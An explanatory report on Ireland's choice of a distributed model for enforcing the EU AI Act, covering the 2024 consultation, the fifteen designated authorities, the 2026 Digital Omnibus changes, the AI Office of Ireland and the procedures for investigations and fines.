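# Ireland's decision to enforce the EU AI Act through existing regulators

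## What did the AI Act require of Ireland, and what did the government decide?

Ireland enforces the European Union's AI Act mostly through regulators it already had. The government chose this arrangement, which it calls a distributed model, on 4 March 2025 and named the first eight bodies. It added more on 22 July, and on 16 September ministers announced a list of fifteen and a plan for a new central office to coordinate them.

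The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Because it is an EU regulation, its rules bind companies and public bodies in Ireland without an Irish statute to repeat them. The Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, and each member state had to decide which ones.

### Who enforces which part of the Act

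The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment set out the levels in *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025), when it announced the March decision. The Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or in schools. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

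The Act allows high-risk systems only under strict conditions. These include risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026). One class of high-risk system is AI that forms a safety part of a product EU law already regulates, such as a toy. The other is AI with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services such as credit.

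The Act also sets lighter duties on transparency. People using a chatbot, for instance, should know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems fall outside all of these groups and face no requirements.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which are trained on large amounts of data, can do many different tasks, and are built into other products by developers. The European Commission alone enforces the rules for companies that provide these models, through its AI Office (a separate body from the AI Office of Ireland, the Irish coordinating office). Those companies have had duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers for providers of the most advanced models on 2 August 2026.

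That left Ireland to organise enforcement of the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties.

### What each member state had to set up

Article 70 of the AI Act, in its current wording (European Commission, *Article 70*), requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, both of which count as "competent authorities". A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market or in use and acts on breaches. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. A state may give these tasks to one body or to several, according to its organisational needs, so the Act permitted either a single AI regulator or a list of fifteen.

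One of each country's market surveillance authorities must also act as its single point of contact on the AI Act for the public, the Commission and other member states. States had until 2 August 2025 to have their authorities in place.

Article 70 also requires the authorities to act independently and impartially. They must have adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanent personnel with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Each state must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities have enough. The expertise requirement is harder to meet when a state has more authorities, since few sectoral regulators employ many AI specialists. Lynch and Davis suggest that Ireland's planned central office, which would give the other authorities access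 to expertise, may be meant to meet this requirement.

A market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation and the data used to train and test a high-risk system. It can also obtain the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority, as the European Commission explains in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

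States were less free in choosing these authorities than Article 70 on its own suggests. The European Commission's *Article 74* contains three rules that fix the choice or presume it:

- For high-risk AI in regulated products, the authority is the one that already polices the product. A state may pick another in appropriate circumstances, if it ensures coordination with the product regulator.
- For high-risk AI that banks, insurers and other regulated financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services, it is the financial supervisor. Here too a state may depart from the default if it ensures coordination.
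- For high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, the justice system and democratic processes, the state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, which come from the EU's data protection rules for police.

So every member state had reason to involve several existing regulators, whatever model it preferred. Article 74 leaves open who enforces the remaining rules, including those for high-risk AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and the bans and transparency duties that apply across all sectors.

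Article 77 required each member state to list, by 2 November 2024, its public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Being listed does not make a body a competent authority. The article originally let these bodies demand documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems, when the bodies needed them for their existing work.

### From consultation to designation

The department responsible for enterprise opened a public consultation on 21 May 2024, asking how Ireland should configure its authorities. The first formal step followed on 31 October 2024, when the junior minister Dara Calleary published the list of fundamental rights bodies. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, in *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*, named nine:

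- An Coimisiún Toghcháin (the electoral commission)
- Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator)
- the Data Protection Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
- the Ombudsman
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

The Department dates cabinet approval of the decision to use existing regulators to 4 March 2025. Some accounts give September 2024, which looks like a mistake. Deirdre Kilroy reported in *Ireland*, an update for the law firm Bird & Bird written after 6 November 2024, that no competent authority had yet been announced. The earlier date most likely comes from confusion with the announcement of September 2025, though that is a guess.

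On 4 March 2025 the cabinet accepted a recommendation from Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, to adopt the distributed model. The eight bodies it approved were the Central Bank of Ireland, the Commission for Communications Regulation, the Commission for Railway Regulation, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Data Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Marine Survey Office of the Department of Transport. The government deferred decisions on further authorities and on a lead regulator to coordinate them all. The Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán had both been on the rights list in October, but Coimisiún na Meán was not among the eight.

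That later decision came on 22 July 2025, according to the law firm Matheson's *Irish Government publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*. Lynch and Davis report that the government agreed that month to designate five more market surveillance authorities.

Three days later, and eight days before the EU deadline, Burke gave the model legal effect by signing the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (S.I. 366/2025). The official gazette published notice of them on 29 July. The regulations covered ten bodies: the original eight, Burke's office and the Minister for Transport. They gave the Central Bank the financial role under Article 74 and the Data Protection Commission the law enforcement role, and assigned particular product laws to the other market surveillance authorities. They also made Burke, as Minister, the single point of contact.

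These first designations stayed within the three cases that Article 74 covers, so the government was following the Act's defaults, and another country with no particular preference for a distributed model might have produced a similar list. Comparing the lists shows that the five additional bodies are Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive, the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. The government's choice of these five is stronger evidence that it preferred a distributed model, because their fields are largely ones for which Article 74 names no authority. It could have created a single new regulator for those fields, but it again chose existing bodies.

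Ministers presented the full list of fifteen authorities on 16 September 2025. In *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said Ireland was among the first six member states to designate their authorities, and promised a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 as the central coordinator. The announcement described all fifteen as designated, but not all of them had yet been designated in law. In June 2026, Lynch and Davis still described the last five as awaiting an amendment to the 2025 instrument. An amendment to designate further market surveillance authorities followed in the Department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, or S.I. 405/2026.

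The central office and the regulators' powers to investigate and fine needed a full statute. The government published the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 June 2026, and the President of Ireland announced its signature on 21 July in *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). Parliament passed it without amendment, which Matheson, in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), called somewhat unusual. The statute's provisions start on the day or days the Minister sets, rather than on signature.

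### What the EU changed in 2026

In the same month, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and changed how supervision is divided between national authorities and the Commission. Its stated reasons for the delay include missing technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities. Ireland had made its first designations on time, but many of the rules its regulators had prepared for were still postponed.

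The table shows the new dates beside the old ones. The old dates come from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* and, for the sandbox, from Lynch and Davis. In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
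| Two new bans, on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on national authorities | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
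| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Lynch and Davis give different new dates for the added bans and the sandboxes, but they wrote before the Council adopted the final text.

The high-risk rules, where Irish regulators' sectoral knowledge should matter most, do not apply until December 2027. Many existing systems will be exempt even then, because the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law.

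The change in supervision may matter more in the long run. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of general-purpose models and two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. The second is any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

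Only the first kind has exceptions. They are mostly in fields where Article 74 already points to a particular regulator: AI in regulated products, certain systems from financial institutions, law enforcement and border authorities, and AI in the administration of justice. Critical infrastructure is also exempt.

The AI Office exclusively supervises the company that provides the system, and supervises those who use it only if they belong to the same group as the provider. For example, if a model developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer, but Irish authorities supervise an unrelated Irish employer that uses the tool. If an independent software firm had built the same tool on another company's model, and the tool was not part of a large platform, national authorities would supervise both the firm and the employer.

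An Irish regulator that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can still ask the Office to act by sending a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

The Omnibus also changed how the nine fundamental rights bodies get documents. Under the new Article 77, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if it does not already hold them. The rights bodies can still approach companies directly where other laws allow it, but for anything they seek under the AI Act, they now depend on the cooperation of the sector's regulator.

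## Why did the government choose existing regulators over one new one?

Ministers gave four reasons for using existing regulators: the knowledge these bodies already had, easier compliance for businesses, Ireland's ambition to lead on digital regulation, and the principle that new functions should follow existing remits. The first is the most convincing, at least for regulated products and finance. But several respondents to the government's consultation had argued for a central authority, including a regulator that the government later designated under the Act.

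### The consultation

The choice of authorities was one of the few parts of the AI Act that Ireland could shape, because member states have no discretion over how to interpret the rules for companies. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described options ranging from a centralised model to a distributed one based on sectors. It said the choice would involve trade-offs, since a distributed model, for example, might give better access to sectoral expertise but make coordination harder.

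The consultation closed on 16 July 2024 with 62 submissions from companies, industry groups, regulators, trade unions, private individuals and others. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation* found no clear consensus on the model. Many respondents suggested a "hybrid", in which a central coordinating body would work with sectoral authorities. The summary does not give the number who favoured each option.

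In the consultation submissions that the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment published, "hybrid" covered quite different proposals. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which represents US companies there, tentatively raised a "hub-and-spoke" approach, in which one market surveillance authority would consult sectoral bodies. It thought a centralised approach could lack sectoral expertise and take considerable time and resources to set up, while a decentralised one would need more coordination and legal clarity. IBM wanted a central AI authority to handle oversight and enforcement while sectoral bodies kept their specialist knowledge.

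The Industry Research and Development Group, a business association, recommended a model closer to the one Ireland adopted, with sector-based authorities and a central body to hold them to common principles. It worried that a central regulator would neglect small firms and that a distributed system would neglect niche sectors.

Under the American Chamber's version of a hybrid, sectoral regulators would mainly have advised, whereas under the model the government eventually chose, they enforce the Act. Support for a hybrid was therefore not necessarily support for the government's model.

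### Where respondents disagreed

The most detailed case for a central authority came from the Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg), which oversees telecoms and post and already checks radio equipment on the Irish market. ComReg's submission proposed one market surveillance authority for AI in regulated products and for most of the uses listed in Annex III. The proposal excluded finance, law enforcement and the other fields for which the Act identifies an authority. This central authority could be a new agency or an existing regulator with a larger mandate, and sectoral regulators would assist it when a case needed their expertise.

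ComReg preferred a central authority, partly because it expected few cases of high-risk AI in radio equipment. With so few cases, any AI experts it hired would have too little to do and would not build up experience, and its staff would have to revisit the procedures each time a case came up. ComReg held this preference even though it acknowledged a preliminary European Commission paper that could greatly increase the number of cases by treating every security feature that uses AI in radio equipment as high-risk.

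ComReg had an obvious interest in avoiding a job that it thought would require new funding, such as a levy. Still, its point about rare cases probably applies even more to the Commission for Railway Regulation, which is responsible for cableways under the Act, but the government chose both bodies.

Farries, Kwarkye and colleagues (2024) at University College Dublin's Centre for Digital Policy also opposed having many authorities in *UCD Centre for Digital Policy Submission to the Department of Enterprise*. They thought even one or two authorities would find it challenging to meet the Act's requirement for permanent staff with wide-ranging expertise. They preferred to bring in sectoral knowledge by giving affected groups a formal role throughout an authority's decision-making.

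They also warned that authorities with overlapping fields could issue contradictory guidance, and that companies might seek out the most lenient one. The second worry seems weaker because the product often determines who regulates it. A medical device maker, for example, cannot choose to be supervised by the railway regulator. Companies might have more choice with software that they could market for several uses.

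Chartered Accountants Ireland, a professional body, wanted a single new authority, mainly because small businesses would need clear guidance and an obvious point of contact. It cited the Data Protection Commission as a centralised model that had worked. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, however, called Ireland's data protection enforcement "lethargic".

ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) nevertheless named the Data Protection Commission as a possible central authority, so its complaint was evidently about weak enforcement, not centralisation. ICCL proposed that existing product regulators cover AI in the products they already regulated, while the central authority would enforce the bans and oversee most Annex III uses. Finance and other sectors that already had a market surveillance authority would be exceptions.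 The central authority would also employ enough technical experts to support the other regulators.

The clearest support for sectoral enforcement came from fields that were already heavily regulated. The Central Bank backed its own designation for finance, arguing that AI's risks depend on context and that many existing rules already covered the financial activities the Act treats as high-risk. It wanted each supervisor to stay accountable for its own supervision, regardless of who coordinated them. It did not argue for sectoral enforcement across the whole economy, and ComReg's proposal exempted finance, so the two regulators' positions are compatible. A respondent from EIT Health, a health innovation network, also preferred a sectoral approach, arguing that health technology needs specialist oversight and that a central regulator could delay lower-risk products.

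Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, set out the advantages of both models but did not choose between them. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) took no position either. Its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* (2024) dealt mostly with the powers and resources of the fundamental rights bodies, and how they would coordinate with each other and with the market surveillance authorities. IHREC thought it should be one of these bodies, but said it would need more money and staff, partly because it had no in-house expertise in the new problems AI raises for fundamental rights. It wanted a clear division of roles, and human rights and equality expertise inside the market surveillance authorities as well. It expected the list of rights bodies to be short, but the government named nine.

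### The reasons ministers gave

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment gave its reasons for choosing the distributed model in its introduction to the announcement and in a statement by Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI. Much of what ministers said in March 2025 was praise for AI or the AI Act. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, talked about productivity, scientific advances and the need to build trust, which are reasons to enforce the Act well but would apply equally to a single regulator.

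The introduction cited the "deep knowledge and expertise" of established regulators. This argument is strong for regulated products. Someone judging whether the AI in an insulin pump is safe needs to understand insulin pumps, and the medical devices regulator already employs people who understand such products. The argument is weaker for the bans and the transparency duties, which apply in every sector. Even for products, ComReg's objection has some force, because its staff knew radio equipment but had no expertise in governing high-risk AI.

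A central regulator could have consulted the sectoral bodies, as ComReg and the American Chamber had proposed. The sectoral bodies' knowledge is therefore a reason to put them in charge only if the body with the knowledge should also make the decision. There is a decent case that it should, because centralising AI enforcement would create some coordination problems while removing others. For example, if a central authority assessed the AI in a medical device and the existing regulator assessed the rest, they could reach conflicting conclusions.

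Smyth said using existing authorities would make compliance easier for businesses. She did not explain how, but presumably she meant that firms would deal with a regulator they already knew. That should be true for a company in one regulated sector, but an employer that buys a tool for screening job applicants may have had little contact with any regulator. A company that sells AI in several sectors may have to deal with several regulators, a problem Coimisiún na Meán had warned about. The government published no estimate of how many firms fall into each group, so it's hard to say whether compliance becomes easier overall.

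Smyth also called the decision a step towards making Ireland an EU centre of expertise for digital and data regulation, and said that good implementation would help attract investment. This ambition doesn't favour either model. ComReg had used it to argue for a central authority, warning that dispersing the work would put Ireland's reputation at risk, and ICCL thought robust enforcement could restore credibility that Ireland was losing. In 2026 Smyth herself linked the ambition to the central part of the system, the AI Office of Ireland. The Anglo-Celt's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* quoted her describing the office as a "world-class focal point" for AI regulation, innovation and expertise.

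The government gave its last reason in September 2025, six months after the decision. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said that any new regulatory function must match existing remits and expertise, and go into existing structures, to keep regulation coherent and efficient. This principle mostly restates the decision as a rule, and the department made an exception to it in the same announcement by promising a new central office.

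The EU deadline for designating authorities probably also made existing bodies more attractive, although ministers did not mention it when they explained the choice. In March 2025 Ireland had five months left before the deadline, and a new agency would have needed time to set up. The justification changed little afterwards. The Government of Ireland's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), an outline of the planned statute, again described the model as using established sectoral regulators.

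### Can a central office do what a single regulator would?

The strongest arguments for a single regulator are about the shortage of technical staff, the consistency of decisions, the handling of complaints, and AI that crosses sectors. The government's answer is the central office, which would coordinate the authorities and give them access to shared expertise. This answers some of the arguments better than others.

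Staffing is probably the hardest problem. ComReg predicted that sectoral agencies would compete for the same few specialists, on public pay scales that already looked too low. It also objected to the Department's suggestion that one authority could house a group of experts and send them to other regulators as needed. ComReg doubted that this would satisfy the Act's requirement for adequate resources or preserve each regulator's independence, and it expected difficulties with confidential documents.

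The confidentiality problem looks fixable, since legislation can allow authorities to share information, as both the Central Bank and ICCL requested. Staffing is a bigger concern. ComReg cited a 2021 European Commission estimate that supervision would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, and thought Ireland would need more because it hosts so many large technology companies. Even 25 people split among fifteen authorities would average fewer than two each. Unless the government funds far more posts, the distributed model depends on how many experts the central office can hire for the authorities to share.

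A central office can also help regulators interpret the Act consistently. But if two of them read a rule differently, the office can settle the matter only if they agree to a common reading or it has the power to overrule them. A single regulator would settle such differences internally. Commission guidelines and court rulings should leave less room for disagreement over time.

Complaints are the easiest part. Someone who thinks a company has broken the Act needs one place to send a complaint, and an office can forward it to the right regulator without having any power over that regulator. The Act already requires a single point of contact.

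The bans were an early test of how Ireland would handle rules that cross sectors, and it did not go well. They had applied since 2 February 2025, but five months later Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at ICCL, was still asking the government to designate authorities to enforce them. Shrishak (2025) was also concerned that the authorities lacked adequate resources. A new agency might not have been ready either, but the government could have given the bans to one existing body, as ICCL had suggested a year earlier, without waiting to settle the rest of the system.

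The central office's ability to make up for weaknesses in this model also depends on its independence. Under the October 2025 plans, it would have been part of the Department. RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* reported that ICCL wanted an independent body instead, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. The government's outline of the legislation made the office independent by statute, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026).

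### The missing impact analysis

The Department asked respondents to support their views with evidence but published little of its own. Neither its summary of the consultation nor its announcements of March and September 2025 contain a cost estimate or an account of how officials compared the distributed model with a single regulator.

Irish departments normally set out the costs and benefits of proposed legislation and its alternatives in a regulatory impact analysis. No such analysis of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill appears to have been public when parliament's Oireachtas Library & Research Service prepared its briefing, the *Bill Digest* (2026).

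An analysis at that stage would have come more than a year after the decision, too late to inform it. It could still have tested ComReg's claim that a central authority would be more cost-effective against the government's claim that using existing structures was efficient. Both are plausible. A single regulator avoids paying for the same specialists in several places, and existing regulators already have premises, legal teams and relationships with the companies they supervise. Which saving is larger depends mostly on how many AI specialists each of the fifteen authorities would need, and the Department gave no figure for that when it announced the authorities.

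## Which bodies enforce the Act in Ireland, and how do they work together?

Thirteen regulators check AI systems in Ireland. Two government ministers are also competent authorities, mainly because they approve the independent bodies that assess certain products before sale. The AI Office of Ireland coordinates all fifteen, but it cannot tell a regulator how to decide a case. Most of the regulators must go through an independent adjudicator and the High Court before they can impose a fine.

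### The fifteen authorities

| Authority | Usual field | Role under the AI Act | Stage of designation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial services | Market surveillance: high-risk AI in financial services | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) | Telecoms and post | Market surveillance and notifying: radio equipment | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
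| Commission for Railway Regulation | Rail safety | Market surveillance: cableways | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) | Competition and consumer protection | Market surveillance: regulated products | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
| Data Protection Commission | Data protection | Market surveillance: high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
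| Health and Safety Authority | Workplace safety | Market surveillance: regulated products | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medicines and medical devices | Market surveillance and notifying: medical devices | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
| Marine Survey Office | Safety of ships and boats | Market surveillance: recreational craft | March 2025 decision; S.I. 366/2025 |
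| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Government department | Notifying: seven product laws | S.I. 366/2025 |
| Minister for Transport | Government department | Notifying: recreational craft and cableways | S.I. 366/2025 |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Media and online safety | Market surveillance | July 2025 decision; S.I. 405/2026 |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Energy and water | Market surveillance | July 2025 decision; S.I. 405/2026 |
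| Health Service Executive (HSE) | Public health services | Market surveillance | July 2025 decision; S.I. 405/2026 |
| National Transport Authority | Public transport | Market surveillance | July 2025 decision; S.I. 405/2026 |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment rights | Market surveillance | July 2025 decision; S.I. 405/2026 |

The Irish statutory instrument S.I. 366/2025 gives the first eight regulators their roles on different legal bases. The Central Bank's role comes from Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which covers financial institutions, and the Data Protection Commission's comes from Article 74(8), which covers law enforcement and related fields. A schedule matches the other six to product laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The CCPC and the Health and Safety Authority appear to share the products that lack a more specialised regulator, such as toys, lifts and pressure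 equipment.

Four notifying authorities approve the bodies that assess products under the twelve laws that Section A contained at the time. The enterprise minister does this for seven of the laws, the transport minister for two, the Health Products Regulatory Authority for the two on medical devices, and ComReg for the one on radio equipment. Ministers therefore have this role for most of the products, while regulators police the products themselves.

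The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment says only that S.I. 405/2026 designates "further bodies" for market surveillance. The five later regulators are almost certainly among them. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), the Irish statute on enforcement, lists all five as authorities that can seek fines, and the list covers only market surveillance authorities designated under these regulations.

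The Department's description does not specify each body's task. Some tasks probably follow from the bodies' existing fields. For example, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities would cover AI in energy and water infrastructure. But none of the fifteen bodies is an education regulator, so there is no obvious supervisor for AI that marks exams or decides university admissions.

### One bank with two AI systems

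A bank might use one AI system to score loan applicants and another to rank job applicants. Both uses are high-risk under Annex III, but different regulators would probably oversee them.

The Central Bank would supervise the bank's use of the loan system, because Article 74(6) covers high-risk AI that financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services, which clearly includes deciding who gets a loan. The article probably doesn't cover the hiring system, since a bank recruits staff much as any other employer does. The Workplace Relations Commission would most likely supervise that system, though this depends on what S.I. 405/2026 assigns to the body. If a model developer built the hiring system on its own model, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the developer.

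If the bank bought the loan system from a software company, it is less clear who supervises that company. The Central Bank supervises the bank's use of the system, but Article 74(6) does not clearly put the software company under the Central Bank too, because it is not a financial institution. The Irish statute lets the Central Bank fine companies that breach the duties of providers, importers and distributors, but that power could apply only to financial institutions, since a bank that builds its own system is also a provider.

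Both systems process personal data, so the Data Protection Commission can investigate them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whichever regulator is responsible under the AI Act. The Commission's market surveillance role does not cover either system, but as one of the nine fundamental rights bodies, it could seek documents about them through the supervising regulator. If the documents were not enough to show whether the bank had infringed fundamental rights, the Commission could ask the regulator to organise a test. The regulator must consider the request and reply, but the statute appears to let the regulator decide whether a test is needed.

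The statute allows regulators to sign cooperation agreements, under which they share information and one can leave a matter to another. Such an agreement could prevent two AI Act investigations into the same system. It would not prevent a separate GDPR investigation, because the power to leave a matter to another regulator applies only to work under the AI Act.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, but the GDPR already applies. So for now, the Data Protection Commission probably has more power over both systems than either of the regulators that will supervise them under the Act.

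### What the AI Office can require of a regulator

In September 2025 the government wanted the central office to "ensure" consistent implementation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). The statute gives it the weaker task of coordinating the authorities to "encourage" consistency. The Office's other main functions are to:

- act as the single point of contact, a role it took over from the enterprise minister
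- help authorities share information, and support their joint investigations
- help them get technical, legal and regulatory expertise
- run a forum where they can coordinate
- keep a register of banned practices, serious incidents and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure
- promote innovation, AI literacy and public awareness

It may also set up regulatory sandboxes, and must involve the Data Protection Commission in any that use personal data. The forum resembles the National AI Implementation Committee, in which the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) had already brought together all fifteen authorities. The committee met on the day ministers announced the full list.

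The regulators' main duty to the Office is to keep it informed. They must send it copies of the annual market surveillance reports they submit to the European Commission and of the notifications they receive about serious incidents. They must also tell it when they allow a high-risk system onto the market without the usual assessment.

The Oireachtas gave the Office no general power to order a regulator to open a case, to take over a case, or to overrule a decision. The Office can therefore only advise when two regulators interpret the AI Act differently. Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026) overstates the Office's authority when it describes the authorities as "reporting directly" to the Office and the Office as the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland.

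Anyone can complain to the Office or directly to a regulator. The Office makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to a regulator. A regulator that receives a complaint must also assess it, but may then take no further action.

Sandboxes are a partial exception, because the minister can make regulations that provide for the Office to issue guidelines and procedures to other authorities on running sandboxes.

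It is also unclear whether the Office is a market surveillance authority. Article 70 of the AI Act requires the single point of contact to be one, but the Irish statute does not give the Office that status. S.I. 405/2026 may have done so. If it did, the Office could appoint its own investigators but still could not seek fines, because it is not on the statute's list of authorities that can.

### Investigations and fines

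Market surveillance authorities appoint authorised officers. Under the statute, these officers can enter business premises, take away products and records, demand passwords and buy samples under a cover identity. They need consent or a court warrant to enter a home.

An officer who suspects a breach can serve one of two main kinds of notice. A contravention notice covers breaches of duties such as those on transparency, and requires a company to fix the problem or withdraw the product. The company can appeal to the District Court within 14 working days and, if it does, need not comply until the court decides. A prohibition notice is for banned practices and for products that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It can take effect as soon as the company receives it, and an appeal suspends it only if the court agrees.

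Fines take longer. For most regulators, the procedure has five steps:

1. The officer tells the company what breach he or she suspects and considers its response.
2. With the regulator's consent, the officer refers the case to the AI Office of Ireland, which assigns an adjudicator.
3. The company has at least 30 working days to make written submissions. The adjudicator then decides whether it broke the AI Act, on the balance of probabilities, and sets any fine.
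4. The regulator has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It can reject a finding of a breach if it is not satisfied that one took place, but it must accept a finding that there was none.
5. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't appeal, the regulator must ask the court to confirm the decision, and the fine takes effect only when the court does so.

The maximum fines are those in the AI Act, except that public bodies pay no more than €1 million. The Office nominates adjudicators and the minister appoints them, so neither the Office nor the regulator decides alone whether to fine a company. This protects companies but adds cost.

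The regulator pays the adjudicator a fixed amount for every working day from assignment to decision, but the fine goes to the state. This could discourage a small regulator from bringing a difficult case. The adjudicator also earns more when a case takes longer, which seems like a poor incentive.

Requiring the regulator's consent is awkward for the HSE, which provides public health services and may well use the kinds of AI it supervises. If one of its officers suspected the HSE of a breach, the officer could not refer the case unless the HSE agreed.

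The Central Bank and the CCPC follow different procedures. The Central Bank uses the inquiry and sanctions system it already applies to financial firms, so the bank in the example could face one procedure over its loan system and another over its hiring system. At the CCPC, a panel of at least three members decides, excluding any member who ordered the investigation. A court must then confirm the decision.

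The CCPC seems to lack the power to fine for banned AI practices. The statute lists the articles of the AI Act whose breach the CCPC can punish with a fine, but omits Article 5, which contains the bans. Yet the same part of the statute sets a maximum for CCPC fines over banned practices, so the omission looks like a drafting mistake. The CCPC can still stop a banned practice with a prohibition notice.

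The Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán also lacked the new fining procedure when the Act came into operation on 31 July 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the whole Act into force except the two lines that extend the procedure to these regulators. Both can issue fines under other laws, and the government may intend to adapt those powers, though this is a guess. The exclusion matters more for the Data Protection Commission because it supervises AI in policing, where a breach could seriously harm people's rights.

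### The minister's influence

ICCL had asked for an independent office with its own budget. Lynch and Davis quote Burke as saying the bill would create a "strong, independent institution". The statute makes the Office independent in performing its functions, but with several qualifications.

The minister can direct the Office to follow government policy on AI, but must put each direction before parliament. This power does not extend to the regulators. A direction also cannot interfere with adjudication and fines, or with the Office's work on coordinating regulators, supporting joint investigations or giving access to expertise. The exemptions do not mention complaints, the register or the role of single point of contact, so a direction could presumably affect those.

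Control over money and staff is probably more important. The minister decides each year how much to advance to the Office, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure. The Office needs both ministers' approval to appoint staff and set their pay. A government that wanted a weaker Office could underfund it without giving any direction that parliament would see. The Office's main value to the regulators is its expertise, so underfunding would quickly reduce what it could do for them.

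The minister also appoints the seven board members and can remove them on specified grounds. Members must come from a selection process run by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body, but the statute exempted the first board.

Parliament had little time to examine these arrangements in the final bill. A joint committee held four public hearings between February and May 2026, but they concerned the government's earlier outline. Lynch and Davis noted on 23 June that the committee had not yet published its report. The Dáil, the lower house, held its first main debate on the bill on 24 June and finished with it on 30 June (Chartered Governance Institute, 2026), eleven days after the bill was published.

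### The position in late 2026

The Office has existed in law since 31 July 2026. The government announced Paul Byrne as the Office's first chief executive in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). Byrne was previously responsible for education, innovation and AI at the Medical Council of Ireland. Before that, he worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the regulators he now has to coordinate.

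Mary Doyle chairs the board. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* lists the other six members as:

- Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin
- Michelle Kearney, from the enterprise department
- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer at Carne
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and business leader
- Alessandra Sala, who works on AI at the image company Shutterstock
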